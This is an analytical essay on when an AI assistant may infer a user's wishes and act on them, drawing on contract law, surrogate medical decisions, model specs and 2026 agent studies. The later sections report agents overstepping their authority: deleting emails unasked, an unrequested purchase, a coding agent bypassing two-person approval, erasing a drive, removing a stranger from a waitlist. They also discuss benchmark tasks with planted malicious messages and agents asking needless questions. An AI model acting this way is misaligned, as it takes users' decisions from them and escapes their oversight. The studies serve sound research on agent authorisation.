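Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this body of law to the robot that moves boxes across a room with a vase in its path. A person doing the same job, under a contract that pays for each box and doesn't mention vases, would walk around the vase. Human contracts include implied terms as well as written ones, and a worker who smashed the vase might lose the job, get a bad reputation, feel ashamed or have to pay for the damage.

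They don't conclude that engineers should program the robot to protect vases. The boxes might contain medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing down a community's norms for all such cases is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose that AI systems learn to work out, as the worker does, what the surrounding community would say about this vase in this situation.

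Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on economists' work on what to do when some goals can't go into a contract. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. Similarly, a designer who can measure fares precisely but comfort only roughly may get better bookings by rewarding low fares less strongly than the measurements allow.

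If a person replaces an AI system's planned action with their own choice, a badly aligned system loses more, by its own standard, than a well-aligned one. A system's willingness to ask for input could therefore be evidence that it is well aligned. But a system could ask often about choices where it expected the person to agree and not ask about the rest, so an evaluator would have to check what it asked about as well as how often.

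Contract theory applies imperfectly to AI systems. Much of it is about paying people enough to set their own interests aside, whereas an AI system has, in principle, only the goal its designer gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the written goal can differ from the intended one, and the system then acts against the designer's interests much as a self-interested worker would. Bargaining tactics are less relevant, since designers don't negotiate with a machine over its reward.

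The sanctions also differ, because nobody can sue a booking assistant or make it feel ashamed. Its knowledge of a norm has to affect its behaviour in some other way. Modern language models have learned a great deal about human norms from text, but that isn't sufficient. In the letter-writing tests described earlier, a model that could recognise unsuitable preferences still used them in the letter. In 2025, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* described the specific implications of incomplete contracts for language models as underexplored.

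### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Doctors face the same problem with higher stakes. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, describes the order they usually follow. A living will comes first. If there isn't one, relatives or legal representatives work out what the patient would presumably want. If an emergency leaves no time for that, the doctors act in the patient's best interests.

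The middle step uses a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they were able to, and the moral claim that this is the right choice. A relative who follows this standard must set aside their own opinion about what would be best.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which it is very hard to infer what the patient would have wanted. S, a married woman of 26, suffered severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

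The best-interests standard can't easily settle such a case. When one treatment is plainly better, doctors can recommend it without knowing much about the patient. The hard decisions are between a longer life and a more comfortable one, and the better choice depends on how the patient would weigh the two.

### How well relatives predict

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined the results of 16 studies. In each study, patients imagined that they could no longer make decisions and said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation. Separately, a surrogate (the person who would decide for them) predicted their answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers.

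Surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so this is little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect prediction. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment preferences beforehand didn't help.

Some individual studies did find that discussion helped. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* covers studies in which agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about their values. The second result is more relevant to an AI system because it suggests that knowing a person's reasons may help a predictor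 more than a list of past choices does.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) then compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

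The tie is less surprising when most people agree. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so predicting refusal for everyone would have been right 75% of the time. But this rule would be wrong about everyone in the other 25%, whereas someone who knew them might have identified some of them, even with the same average accuracy.

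All these figures come from hypothetical scenarios. Nobody can ask unconscious patients what they want, so the studies don't show how well surrogates predict in a real crisis. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that stress and grief would make surrogates less accurate.

### Predicting a patient's choice from their own records

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program that would predict a patient's choice from the survey answers of people of similar age, gender and background. Critics objected that relying on other people's values fails to respect the patient, even when the prediction is correct. Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with a personalised version, usually called the P4. It would use a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, such as health records, emails, social media posts and questionnaire answers.

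Besides predicting which treatment a patient would want, the P4 would estimate how strongly the patient held that preference, how certain they were, and how they would want others to make the decision. For example, a patient might prefer that their daughter choose, even if she chose wrongly. Developers could give medical records more weight than shopping history by training the model on them more often.

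The closest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a study of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on health, ageing and retirement. The researchers trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. One used demographic data, one used information that medical records usually contain, and one added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%.

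This is a modest result for the personalised approach. The models learned from survey answers, not emails, and predicted only one decision. The 70.6% is also hard to compare with the 68% from the 2006 review, which covered many treatments. A fairer comparison is with the partners, who answered the same question about the same people.

Language models have done well at predicting other attitudes. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model used interviews to predict people's preferences and values about 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. It is uncertain whether this carries over to medicine. Cheng and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, report that earlier models predicted average patient choices about 70% of the time, but it remained unclear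 how well they could predict the varied choices of individuals. No hospital had deployed an AI surrogate as of October 2025, according to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient left good evidence of their wishes, doctors can use it without a model, and if they didn't, the model has nothing to work from. This overlooks cases where hundreds of small clues point weakly in one direction and no relative has time to read them all. A model could help there, but it would have to extrapolate from emails about work and holidays to a decision about a ventilator, which is a much bigger extrapolation than from ten Monday flights to a family holiday.

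Another objection is that nobody could check the predictions, because a patient who dies can't confirm the choice and one who recovers may have changed because of the illness. Earp and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that relatives' predictions have the same problem, so the fair test is to compare methods on people who can still answer. Researchers could also compare predictions with the views of people who are about to lose capacity. These tests would be useful, but they share the weakness of the 2006 review, since what people say about an imagined coma may not be what they would want in a real one.

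Critics also point out that a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question. In the case of S, her husband and her parents might each get the prediction they hoped for by phrasing the question differently. Earp and colleagues expect careful testing of prompts to reduce this problem, and note that people are sensitive to wording too.

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style propose a variation that avoids several of these difficulties. The model would draft an advance directive while the person was still well, and the person would correct it. The prediction would then only prompt the person to state their wishes, and the corrected directive would be an express instruction, which ranks first in the medical order of priority.

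### What AI laboratories tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both contain rules for handling unstated wishes. The constitution describes how Anthropic's Claude models should think and behave. Both companies revise these documents from time to time.

The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec sort instructions into levels of authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top and guidelines, which are defaults on matters such as style, at the bottom. Context, background knowledge and the user's history can override a guideline implicitly, but only an explicit instruction can override defaults one level higher. History therefore has a definite rank, as a course of dealing does in contract law. If a user has always wanted short answers, the model can keep its answers short without being told again, but it can't infer from past conversations that a stronger rule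 no longer applies.

OpenAI asks its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and to consider the plausible unstated goals of users, developers and others. But it limits what they may do on their own initiative. If a user describes a conflict with a colleague, for example, the model can suggest what to say but must not contact the colleague unprompted.

When a user's intention is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several interpretations, or make a safe guess, and state its assumptions or ask a question where appropriate. It should usually attempt the task before asking, unless a wrong assumption would cause serious problems or the request is too vague. This resembles the value-of-information calculation without the numbers. When the model takes actions rather than just answering, OpenAI asks it to be cautious and to minimise the expected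 harm from irreversible mistakes. A booking assistant that followed this rule might reserve a refundable fare and explain why.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 distinguishes what a person asks for from the goal behind the request and from the unstated standards the result should meet. Someone who wants a bug fixed presumably wants the rest of the program to work, and doesn't want Claude to rewrite it in another language. Anthropic warns against reading requests too literally, because someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. It also warns against reading them too freely, because someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want new arguments. Claude should not assume too much about what someone "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

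The constitution also covers gaps in the instructions of operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. If an operator deploys Claude to support one software product and a user asks a general programming question, Claude should usually help, because the operator would probably want that. In another example, an operator asks for replies in formal English only, and a user writes in French. The operator may have wanted English, or may have wanted formality and never thought about French speakers. If the context doesn't show which, Claude might reply formally in both English and French.

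On long tasks, waiting for a human to answer can waste hours. Anthropic suggests that Claude look for a way to ask while it continues working, or make its choices clear and easy to undo. The best time to stop for confirmation is usually just before an action that could destroy something.

OpenAI and Anthropic handle gaps in their documents differently. OpenAI leaves decisions outside its fixed rules to developers and users. This resembles the economists' solution to incomplete contracts, which is to decide in advance who has the final say on anything the contract omits. Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the constitution most coherent, in light of the text, Anthropic's stated reasons and its broader intentions.

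Anthropic's approach can handle cases where no user has an opinion, or where the user's opinion is part of the problem. But coherence is a matter of judgement. In the study by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues described earlier, AI judges often read the same principle in OpenAI's Model Spec differently. A model that fills gaps by interpretation may fill them differently from its successor, which will make the result harder for users to predict. OpenAI's approach is more predictable when the user has indicated what they want, but otherwise the model has to guess.

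### Comparing the three orders

| Practice | Which source wins | What happens when all are empty | Who bears the cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Written terms, then conduct under this contract, then earlier dealings, then trade custom | The law supplies a term such as a reasonable price, or refuses to enforce a contract with no quantity | The party whose reading loses, who could often have written the term |
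| Medicine | The patient's stated wishes, then what the patient would have chosen | Doctors act in the patient's best interests | The patient, while relatives may have to live with the decision |
| AI laboratories | Explicit instructions, within the company's fixed rules, then the most plausible intention | The model makes a safe or reversible guess, or asks | Usually the user, and sometimes other people |

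Each field's order of fallback rules suits what the affected person can do about a mistake. Merchants can read the rules and write a better contract next time, so they can learn from a harsh default to be explicit. A harsh default would be pointless for an unconscious patient, who can't respond to it. A user is usually in between, able to answer a question but unlikely to have read the Model Spec. The laboratories' preference for stated assumptions and reversible steps makes sense for such a person, as long as the assistant notices the gap and the user reads its message.

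The practices also differ in how much weight they give to what other people want. Contract law accepts trade custom because merchants can be expected to know it and can contract out of it. Medical ethicists are far more divided about using population data, even where it predicts a patient's wishes as accurately as a relative does. An assistant with a new customer has little except population data. Few people would object if it used that data to choose an aisle seat, which the customer can change before the flight. Objections become stronger as decisions become more personal and harder to reverse.

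## When an inferred preference is not permission to act

Suppose the traveller asks which flights would arrive by nine on Monday. Based on three past bookings, the assistant is 99.8% sure they will choose the direct flight, so it books that one. The traveller was about to choose that flight, but the assistant has spent their money when they had only asked for information.

The methods described so far estimate what someone would like, but they don't determine whether an assistant may act on that estimate. The law covers this question in detail for human agents.

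### Actual authority

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which courts often cite, summarizes the American rules. An agent has "actual authority" to do something if, at the time, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes it, and that belief accords with the principal's "manifestations", meaning what the principal has expressed in words or conduct. An agent has a duty to act only within that authority.

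Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* teaches students to check both whether an agent's belief is reasonable and whether it rests on the principal's manifestations. The booking assistant's belief was reasonable, but it failed the second test because the traveller had expressed only a wish to know the options.

The rules still leave plenty of room for inference. An agent may do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them. In the examples in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but may not sell a house. Someone hired to buy rare books may sign a purchase contract, but not one that waives the principal's right to a trial over an unrelated matter. By the same reasoning, a traveller who says "book me a flight" has authorised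 the assistant to pick one of the qualifying flights, and the assistant may use past bookings to choose. Past bookings don't authorise it to book a hotel as well, even if they make the traveller's choice of hotel easy to predict.

Past conduct can extend an agent's authority, but two court cases show the limits. In the first, John Holman, a local insurance agent, told a company that its new collector was insured against theft from that day. A week later the collector disappeared with the takings and a company car. The insurer had never authorised Holman to make such promises, but he said he had been making them for ten years. Justice Butler (1937), in *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc*, accepted that a principal who goes along with a series of acts authorises similar ones in future. But the principal must know about the acts, and the evidence showed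 that Holman had only once told the insurer's general agent about such a promise.

If an assistant has added $12 of travel insurance to ten bookings, and the traveller never read the line listing it, those bookings don't give the assistant authority to add it to the eleventh. The assistant would have a better case if it had pointed out the charge each time and the traveller had left it on the booking.

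In the second case, *Weisman v. Saetz*, a woman signed an agreement to sell her mother's property for $1,000 less than the listed price. The buyer argued that the mother's handling of earlier offers showed that the daughter had authority to sell. Chief Justice Hale (1981) drew the opposite conclusion because the mother had accepted those offers herself, which suggested that everyone knew her approval was necessary.

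Suppose the assistant has proposed a direct flight ten times and the traveller has pressed "confirm" each time. The record is good evidence that the traveller likes direct flights. On Hale's reasoning, it also suggests that the traveller expects to confirm each booking. Another hundred confirmations would make the assistant surer of the preference without giving it authority to book without asking.

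Together, the two cases give an agent an incentive to act first and report afterwards, because it may gain authority over time that it would not gain by always asking. A careful assistant can instead ask for standing permission, for example, "If the direct flight costs less than $75 extra, may I book it without checking with you?"

An agent can lose authority through inference more easily than it can gain it. Its authority ends when it should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree, even if the principal has said nothing. If the assistant learns that the client has cancelled Monday's meeting, it should stop booking the flight and check with the traveller.

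These rules were written for people and organisations, so they don't directly settle the legal position of software, but researchers can use them as a standard for judging what an AI agent does.

### Correct guesses, wrong conduct

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with Emily, who asks an AI agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks at once and finds that she has lost nothing of value, since the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions.

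The agent judged the emails correctly and would have passed a test that measured only harm, but Emily had asked for suggestions, so the decision was still hers. She had to search her mailbox to find out that no harm had been done, and she now has reason to do so every time.

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure such behaviour. They collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. Each task defines what counts as finishing it and which actions would go beyond the user's authorisation. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there from the user's account.

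The test environment leaves the forbidden actions possible, because being able to delete a file is different from having permission to. Each task also puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. For example, the instruction may be vague about where to stop, or the permitted route may take more steps than a shortcut. Some tasks include a planted message with instructions to do something the user never requested. A simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

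The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. When the agent finished the task, 19.1% of runs still included an unauthorised action, so a user who checked only the result would often have missed the unauthorised action.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but the models differed. The table also shows how often each model consulted the user before finishing.

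| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Asked first, low effort | Asked first, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 35.9% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 40.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 26.5% | 33.6% |

The researchers chose the original cases because an agent had overstepped, and they built pressure into every task, so the 19.2% does not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. On the other hand, the judge, a language model, looked only for the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so the count omits any others. A human who checked 100 runs agreed with the judge on 97 of them. In one disputed run, the user had asked the agent to send a list of performance dates, and the human, unlike the judge, thought it went too far by also sending the venues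 and ticket types.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under a malicious message (17.6%). Security measures that look for hostile instructions would therefore miss much of this overstepping.

### What the consultation figure shows

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. This difference of about a third is only a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Some tasks may make the limits of the request obvious, which could lead an agent both to ask and to behave well. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and area of work, but not for the individual task, and the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs with a consultation.

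The timing of the questions is another reason for doubt. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs in which the agent asked anything, it asked its first question only after the first unauthorised action, too late to prevent it. Claude Sonnet 5 also asked more often at high effort than at low effort, yet overstepped more.

A better test would require agents to ask in a random half of the runs. It would also need real users, because the simulated user always replied and never tired of questions.

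### Overreach and needless questions

Two other studies from 2026 examined what goes wrong when people delegate real work to AI. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding or running language models. It found 4,367 posts that reported 6,623 separate failures in how an agent had handled a task.

| Failure | Reports | Share of 6,623 failures |
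|---|---|---|
| Acting outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking a serious step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asking for permission needlessly | 81 | 1.2% |

On Reddit, reports of overreach outnumber reports of needless questions by almost ten to one. This ratio doesn't measure how often either failure occurs in delegated tasks, and people may not bother to post about an unnecessary question. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no correlation between how often people reported a failure on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it.

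The survey is more useful for comparing how much each failure matters. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the severity of needless questions at 1.9, among the lowest of the 23 kinds of failure, and bypassing a security control at 4.2. They also thought the more serious failures were generally harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and all of them used agents often, so the results would exclude people who had given up on agents because of constant questions.

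*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. In 261 of them, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In 44 incidents, which may overlap with the 261, permission granted for one purpose was extended to others. In one of these, an Amazon coding agent inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve certain changes.

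Some of the 261 cases have little to do with permission to act. In one, an image tool changed a student's skin colour when she asked for a more professional photograph. The databases record harm and public controversy, so they would rarely include an agent that asked too many questions. The study therefore confirms that overreach happens in many forms, but it can't show whether it is more common than excessive caution.

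### Permission rules written by users

An agent would not have to infer its authority or keep asking if people could state in advance what it may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

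One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the others, including all seven overreaching ones, to the user. People in the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

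| | User approves every action | Model decides what to refer | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than approving every action did after statistical adjustment. The 14.5-point gap between the rules and the model's review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

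Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and they then usually said yes. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why this group approved more. They saw only the actions that their own rules had referred to them, so the approval rates aren't directly comparable between groups, though this group's rate was higher for each of the seven actions. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

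"Overreach" here means going beyond the original tasks. An action that the user knowingly approves is no longer unauthorised, and some participants may have welcomed the offer of a lounge pass. Other approvals look less considered. Participants were asked 56 times to approve an action that they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take. They approved it 24 times.

### How widely an assistant should infer its authority

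People delegate to save effort, and an assistant that asks for approval at every step saves them much less of it. Participants who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each. At that rate, supervising a trip with 100 small steps would take about 13 minutes. Frequent requests may also stop working as a safeguard. Wang and colleagues warn that approval can become a "rubber stamp" as people get used to giving it.

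Yan's results only partly support the worry about careless approval. Participants who had to review every action approved about 94% of the necessary ones but only 40% of the overreaching ones, so they were clearly telling them apart. The study took about 11 minutes, though, and people's attention might not last through months of use.

The argument for interpreting an assistant's authority narrowly is that people value control even when the assistant guesses correctly. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, describes "delegation regret", in which a user accepts that the agent did something competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. Fifteen of the 20 participants wanted better previews of the agent's actions, and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. Zhang and colleagues add that users may have to answer for what an agent does in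 their name, especially at work.

A limit based on what the traveller has expressed still holds when the assistant's beliefs about the traveller are wrong. A defender of wide inference could reply that the wish for control is one more preference, so the assistant could estimate how much the traveller minds being bypassed and subtract that from the benefit of acting. But the estimate would come from the same model of the traveller whose reliability is in doubt. An assistant that is overconfident about which flight the traveller wants may be just as overconfident that the traveller doesn't want to be consulted.

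### Scaling the evidence to the stakes

A compromise is to require stronger evidence for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. The laboratories' rules on gaps already lean this way, and the value-of-information calculation gives the idea a number. Suppose again that a question costs the traveller $5, and that it always gets the right answer. If a wrong guess would cost L dollars, the assistant should act without asking only when its confidence is above

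1 − 5/L

The last column below shows how many consistent choices in a row would establish that confidence from the record alone, using the same 95% limit as in the discussion of small samples.

| Choice | Cost of a wrong guess | Confidence needed | Consistent choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seat the traveller can easily change | $10 | 50% | 5 |
| A flight with a $40 change fee | $40 | 87.5% | 23 |
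| A flight with no refund | $390 | 98.7% | 233 |
| A family holiday with no refund | $5,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

Ten past bookings are enough for the assistant to choose the seat, but not to make any of the other choices. For expensive and irreversible decisions, no realistic history would be long enough, so the assistant should ask.

On its own, the rule gives the wrong answer for Emily's inbox. It would let the agent archive emails, because archiving is easy to reverse and the agent's guesses were good. The assistant therefore has to check first whether the action falls within what the user asked for, or is incidental to it, and only then consider whether it has enough evidence to choose without asking. In AuthorizationBench, 36.6% of all overstepping occurred in tasks where the unauthorised action caused no direct harm, and a rule based only on stakes could permit much of that.

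Current agents don't appear to adjust much to the stakes. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. The people in Yan's experiment adjusted somewhat more. Those who reviewed every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but let it announce their travels publicly only 21% of the time. They approved permanently deleting an old timesheet and buying $12 of insurance about equally often, at around 35%.

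An assistant also has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and it can get this wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a Google coding agent that was clearing one project's temporary files and erased a whole drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. They argue that people can undo an action only if designers arranged for that beforehand. A developer could give the assistant a delete function that always keeps a copy for 30 days, so safety depends less on the assistant's judgement. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to undo afterwards. The assistant could then proceed without requiring an answer, though this protects only users who see the notice.

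Effects on other people are harder to fit into the formula. Wang and colleagues report that an agent exploring a booking system removed another customer from a waiting list and could not restore the place. Adding that customer's loss to L would make the agent more cautious, but the confidence in the formula is only about what the user wants. Neither the user's past choices nor their explicit permission could show that the other customer had agreed to give up the place.
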